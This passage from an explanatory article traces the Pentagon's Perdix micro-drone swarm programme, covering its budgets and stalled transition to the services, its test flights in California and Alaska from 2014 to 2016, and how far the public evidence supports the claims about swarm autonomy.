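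In January 2017 the Strategic Capabilities Office was working with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology companies, to find companies that could build 1,000 drones that year from Lincoln Laboratory's design. The Department of Defense (2017) described the goal more loosely, as batches of up to 1,000.

Roper did not want whichever service took over to buy 100,000 at once and leave them on a shelf for ten years. He preferred small, repeated purchases, improving the drone between them. This would suit the drone's phone parts well, but the service would have to keep training and supplying its units for a product that keeps changing.

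By mid-2017 the possible customers also included the Navy, the Marine Corps and special operations forces, but none had committed. Roper said that the services had not yet decided what they wanted, and that he did not ask partners to sign until they knew what they were signing up for. Wide interest can be a bad sign at this stage, because each service can wait for another to pay.

### What happened next

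Perdix did not reach the Air Force on the schedule set in 2016. The Strategic Capabilities Office was still paying for it when fiscal 2017 ended, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) shows the office planning to continue through fiscal 2019. The seventh generation was to receive $1.6 million in 2017, $7.0 million in 2018 and $10.9 million in 2019. The $19.5 million total is about what Roper had said the whole programme cost in 2016.

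This was less than one per cent of the office's 2019 request. In the same papers, the office asked for $28.4 million for 2019 for Hornet's Nest, another multi-mission drone, which aircraft or ground systems could launch. The two projects sound alike, but whether Hornet's Nest was a rival to Perdix, a successor or unrelated is not public.

The schedule had also slowed. The seventh generation's first flights were due in fiscal 2019, so they could not happen before October 2018, two years after the sixth generation's big test. That was much slower than a new model every six or seven months. The papers classify the seventh-generation work as going to a federally funded research centre, and Lincoln Laboratory is the obvious candidate. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 papers contain a separate line for mass-producing Perdix, so they show no sign of the thousand drones.

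Roper left in February 2018 and a month later took charge of buying equipment for the Air Force, the service he had once expected to adopt the drone. He told CSIS that projects normally took three years or more to leave the office and that there were "a thousand reasons not to transition"; by then, Perdix had been in development for five years.

No service has announced that it adopted Perdix, and no public account describes the programme's outcome or a seventh-generation drone in flight. The 2024 Embry-Riddle report still uses the sixth generation's dimensions and endurance. Most likely, the programme ended without a buyer, or its software and lessons went into other projects under other names. A service could also have adopted the drone secretly, since much of the office's work is classified, but an expendable drone that many units used would be hard to hide for this long.

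The office outlasted the publicity around Perdix. For fiscal 2021, the Pentagon proposed cutting its budget by a third, to $767 million, during what Inside Defense called a brawl over the office's future. Its funding later recovered. HigherGov's *Advanced Innovative Technologies*, a summary of the office's main budget line, shows $732 million in 2021, $940 million in 2025 and a request for $1.16 billion in 2026, enough to support about 25 prototype teams a year. The 2026 projects it lists include a transportable nuclear reactor and classified efforts with names such as Gollum and Lazarus, but not Perdix.

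## Test flights over California and Alaska, 2014 to 2016

Lincoln Laboratory had been testing the drone at the Navy's China Lake range since 2014, according to *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake*, an article by NAVAIR, the Navy command that helped run the 2016 test. The programme therefore flew more often than Defense One's *DoD ramps micro-drones after successful 'swarm' test* (2017) suggests. That article describes a single series of three tests, at Edwards Air Force Base, in Alaska and at China Lake.

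### Edwards Air Force Base, September 2014

In September 2014 the Air Force Test Pilot School dropped Perdix drones from the flare canisters of F-16s. Roper told Air Force Magazine that his team could easily test the swarming on the ground, partly by putting drones on poles. He was more concerned about whether commercial parts would survive a violent ejection into freezing air, which the team could find out only through real drops.

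The office has not published how many drones the pilots dropped, how high or fast the jets flew, or how many drones worked. Roper said of the early versions only that "we weren't as successful".

According to the same interview, the school's first tests were in 2015, and the office ran its first test with the Marine Corps. The 2014 date is better supported, because the office's fact sheet gives the month and Roper had told the *Washington Post* that testing began that year. The Marine Corps test may have been a separate event, since Roper's example was a marine throwing the drone out of the back of a moving aircraft, a method that needs no flare dispenser.

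### Northern Edge, June 2015

Northern Edge brought about 6,000 people and 200 aircraft to Alaska for two weeks. The Strategic Capabilities Office's fact sheet dates the Perdix flights there to September 2015, which is almost certainly a mistake. *Northern Edge 2015, Alaska's premier joint training exercise wraps up*, an Air Force account by Tomasik, gives the dates of the exercise as 15 to 26 June. Bryan's *NE15 hones interoperability during joint exercise* gives the same dates and quotes a colonel who expected the next Northern Edge in two years, so there was no autumn edition. The *Post* also wrote that the flights took place in the summer. The fact sheet's compiler may have repeated the month from the Edwards entry just above.

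The exercise suited the drone well. F-16s and F/A-18s took part, and both types released Perdix. The ranges cover land and a large part of the Gulf of Alaska, so the drones could fly surveillance missions over both.

The radio conditions were also demanding. Bryan (2015), in *NORTHERN EDGE 15 provides prime environment for testing new capabilities*, quotes an engineer who was testing F-16 software amid "many flavors of jamming". Jamming would be a severe test for drones that coordinate by radio, but no official has said whether Perdix flew during it. Bryan counts 18 experiments and initiatives at the exercise and does not mention Perdix, which is unsurprising because the office's work was still secret.

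The Pentagon later gave the *Post* a video of one release. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, describes an F-16 flying at 430 mph in mid-June. An orange and black drone bursts from the dispenser and falls under a parachute. After a few seconds the parachute separates, the wings swing out and the propeller starts.

The 430 mph figure is lower than the Mach 0.9 (about 610 mph at 30,000 feet) that Carter gave for Alaska in his budget speech, the Department of Defense's *Remarks Previewing the FY 2017 Defense Budget*. The two figures may come from different flights, or 430 mph may have been a cockpit reading. Airspeed indicators read low in thin air, so an indicated 430 mph at about 26,000 feet corresponds to roughly Mach 0.9.

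Roper told Defense One that the team could use feedback from a mission to change the software and fly again the next day. This was useful because Northern Edge lasted only two weeks, and a team that had to take every fault back to the laboratory might have had only one attempt at each kind of mission. The hardware took longer to change. By September 2016, Roper was describing the Alaska drones as three design rounds old, which would make them the third or fourth generation.

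### How many drones flew in Alaska?

The *Post*, in the article that UAS Vision reprinted, reported 150 tests in the exercise, 72 of them from fighter jets. A month later, Roper (2016) also gave 150 in his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*. His wording implies that F-16s and F-18s launched all 150, but he was summarising the whole programme in one sentence, and the *Post*'s breakdown is more specific. Troops on the ground probably launched the other 78, by hand or with the slingshot-like launcher.

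The office's fact sheet instead counts 90 missions. This could be consistent with 150 launches if several drones sometimes flew one mission together. The largest group had 20 drones, and if that was one mission, the remaining 130 launches would cover the other 89. Or the office may have counted only flights with a surveillance task and left out simple hardware checks. It has not defined "launch" or "mission", but the most natural reading is that the 150 launches made up the 90 missions.

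Smithsonian magazine says a single F-16 released the swarm of 20. If so, that release accounted for more than a quarter of the launches from jets.

Bob Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, imagined an aircraft dropping 30 drones that would form a network and confuse an enemy's air defences, and added, "We've tested it and it works." The published record of Northern Edge documents a swarm of 20 and surveillance missions, but no test against air defences.

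### How an operator directs a swarm

One person cannot steer a hundred drones, so the operator, like a sports coach, chooses a "play", which is a task for the whole group, such as surveying a field. The drones work out how to divide it. Missy Cummings, a former Navy F/A-18 pilot who directed Duke University's robotics programme, told Smithsonian that a playbook lets a person tell a team of robots what to do without typing lines of code.

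In *Military Drones*, a *60 Minutes* broadcast from January 2017, Roper's team gives eight drones the task of flying down a road. Each drone radios the others to report its position and what it is doing, many times a second while they are first dividing the work. Roper said the aim was for them to settle quickly on a "good enough solution". Finding the best division would take longer, and the drones would have moved by then.

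Sharing information this way also lets the group keep working after it loses drones. Suppose 20 drones are searching a field two kilometres wide, each covering a strip of 100 metres. If two of them fail, the other 18 can cover the field by widening their strips to about 111 metres. No drone is in charge, so losing any one of them would not stop the search. The office calls this "self-healing". It has not published how the drones agree on a new division of the field.

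The drones cannot change the play, which the office says makes the swarm's behaviour predictable. An operator who sends a swarm to search a field knows that it will search that field, but not which drone will take which strip. The office's claim and the producer Mary Walsh's seemingly contradictory statement in CBS News' *Capturing the swarm* can therefore both be true. Walsh says that "even the technicians can't control where they're going".

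Cummings saw no theoretical limit to the size of a swarm, but said that bandwidth, the amount of data the radios can carry, limited it in practice. According to Roper, every Perdix communicates with every other one. A group of n drones contains

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 drones and 5,253 for 103. If each drone had to send a separate message to every other, going from the Alaska swarm to the China Lake swarm would increase the radio traffic about 28-fold. If each one broadcasts a single message that all the others receive, traffic rises only about fivefold. Broadcasting is the obvious choice for this reason, but the drones still have to share the same radio channel, and each one has to process five times as many messages.

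### China Lake, October 2016

Three F/A-18 Super Hornets released the large swarm over China Lake in late October 2016. NAVAIR dates the test to the 25th, while Air Force Magazine and the caption to a Navy video in USNI News' *Navy Super Hornet Micro-drone Experiment* (2017) give the 26th. People on the ground told the drones to patrol a three-square-mile area. The swarm flew a series of missions and finished by circling a point on the ground, according to *DOD successfully tests terrifying swarm of 104 micro-drones* (Gallagher, 2017).

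Roper said the real objective was to make sure the software let the drones work as a team "without us telling it what to do". During the flight, his team pulled individual drones out of the group to see whether the others would detect the loss and pass that information on. They also checked whether the group could recognise a returning drone and assign it work again. Any drone that did not respond within 60 seconds received a kill signal. The team saw the need for the last manoeuvre only after arriving at China Lake, and programmed it within hours.

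The Pentagon declared the test a success in January 2017. Eight months after the flight, the team was still analyzing the data, but Roper was already satisfied with the swarming software.

The number of drones is slightly uncertain. The Pentagon says the jets launched 103. In the broadcast somebody, apparently Roper, calls out "104 in the swarm" and then "104 alive", probably the source of Gallagher's figure. Neither number fits easily with Roper's later statement that upwards of 90 per cent survived release. If 104 drones were alive and the survival rate was only a little over 90 per cent, the jets must have ejected nearly 115. If they ejected 103, as few as 93 or so may have survived.

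NAVAIR quotes its test engineer as saying that the swarm was more than three times larger than any known event, whether launched from the air or the ground. This is wrong about ground launches, because the Naval Postgraduate School had flown 50 drones at once in August 2015, about half as many as at China Lake. The narrower claim in the broadcast, that the swarm was more than three times larger than anything Roper had done before, fits the 20 drones in Alaska.

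### How hard were the conditions?

The Department of Defense reported a temperature of −10 °C for the China Lake test, 30 °C warmer than Roper's design aim of −40 °C. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the batteries would perform at the design temperature. The drones released in Alaska may have flown in colder air, but the office has not published temperatures or release heights for those flights.

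The jets at China Lake were flying at Mach 0.6, although the broadcast describes them as travelling at almost the speed of sound. The MIT students had planned for Mach 0.8, but the jets were probably flying lower than in that plan, in denser air. In a standard atmosphere, the temperature falls to −10 °C at about 12,600 feet, where the dynamic pressure at Mach 0.6 would be about 15,800 pascals, compared with 13,500 pascals in the students' planned launch. If the jets were near that height, the air pushed on the canisters slightly harder than the students had designed for, and only the temperature was milder.

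### What the footage shows, and what it leaves to officials

The video that the Pentagon released in March 2016 shows a single drone, according to *Stars and Stripes*. It is good evidence that the parachute, wings and propeller worked on that flight. The *Post* also reviewed footage of drones moving in packs. The public has only the newspaper's description of that footage and officials' statements as evidence of the swarm of 20.

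The evidence from China Lake is stronger than a clip that officials selected after a test, because a CBS crew spent six days at the range and filmed the main test as it happened. Roper admitted that letting them in had first sounded like "a horrible idea", because he did not want to fail on camera. The footage shows a large group of drones arriving, tightening its formation and changing its pattern.

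The footage cannot show how the drones made their decisions. A hundred drones could look much the same on screen if each had the same destination and a rule for avoiding its neighbours, even if they divided no tasks between them. Removing a drone and checking whether the others take over its work is a much better test, but the office has not published results from such a test. The claim that the swarm shares "one distributed brain" therefore rests on Roper's account.

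Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* describes the swarm moving through a series of waypoints to meet objectives a human controller had set. It concludes that the drones' own decisions appeared to be limited to where they flew. This matches the office's description of plays and Roper's statement that humans would always be "in the loop". The phrase "collective decision-making" in the Pentagon's announcement might suggest that the drones could do more.

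Outside experts were mostly impressed. Peter W. Singer, who wrote a book on robots in war, told Motherboard that the test was "a huge deal" for robotics as well as for warfare. Cummings thought it was significant mainly because it had happened at all. Cummings said there was "a lot of animosity toward drones" and that the test might signal a change of culture within the Navy. That judgement would hold even if the swarming software were quite simple.

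The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticised the programme for leaving its subject unchallenged and not consulting experts who weren't paid by the Pentagon. The complaint is fair, because an independent engineer could have asked what happened when the team removed a drone and how many drones had failed.

### The running totals

By September 2016, before the large test at China Lake, the team had flown Perdix more than 500 times, including about 300 launches from aircraft. By January 2017 the office was reporting that over 670 had "been flown". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second may count individual drones rather than flights, and a drone that a soldier throws by hand and that lands softly can fly again.

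If the figures of 150 for Alaska and 103 for China Lake are both roughly counts of flights, together they make up less than 40 per cent of the total. The office has not publicly described the other 400 or so, apart from an unknown number at Edwards. Many of them were launches from aircraft, since Northern Edge accounts for only 72 of the roughly 300 aircraft launches that had taken place by September 2016.
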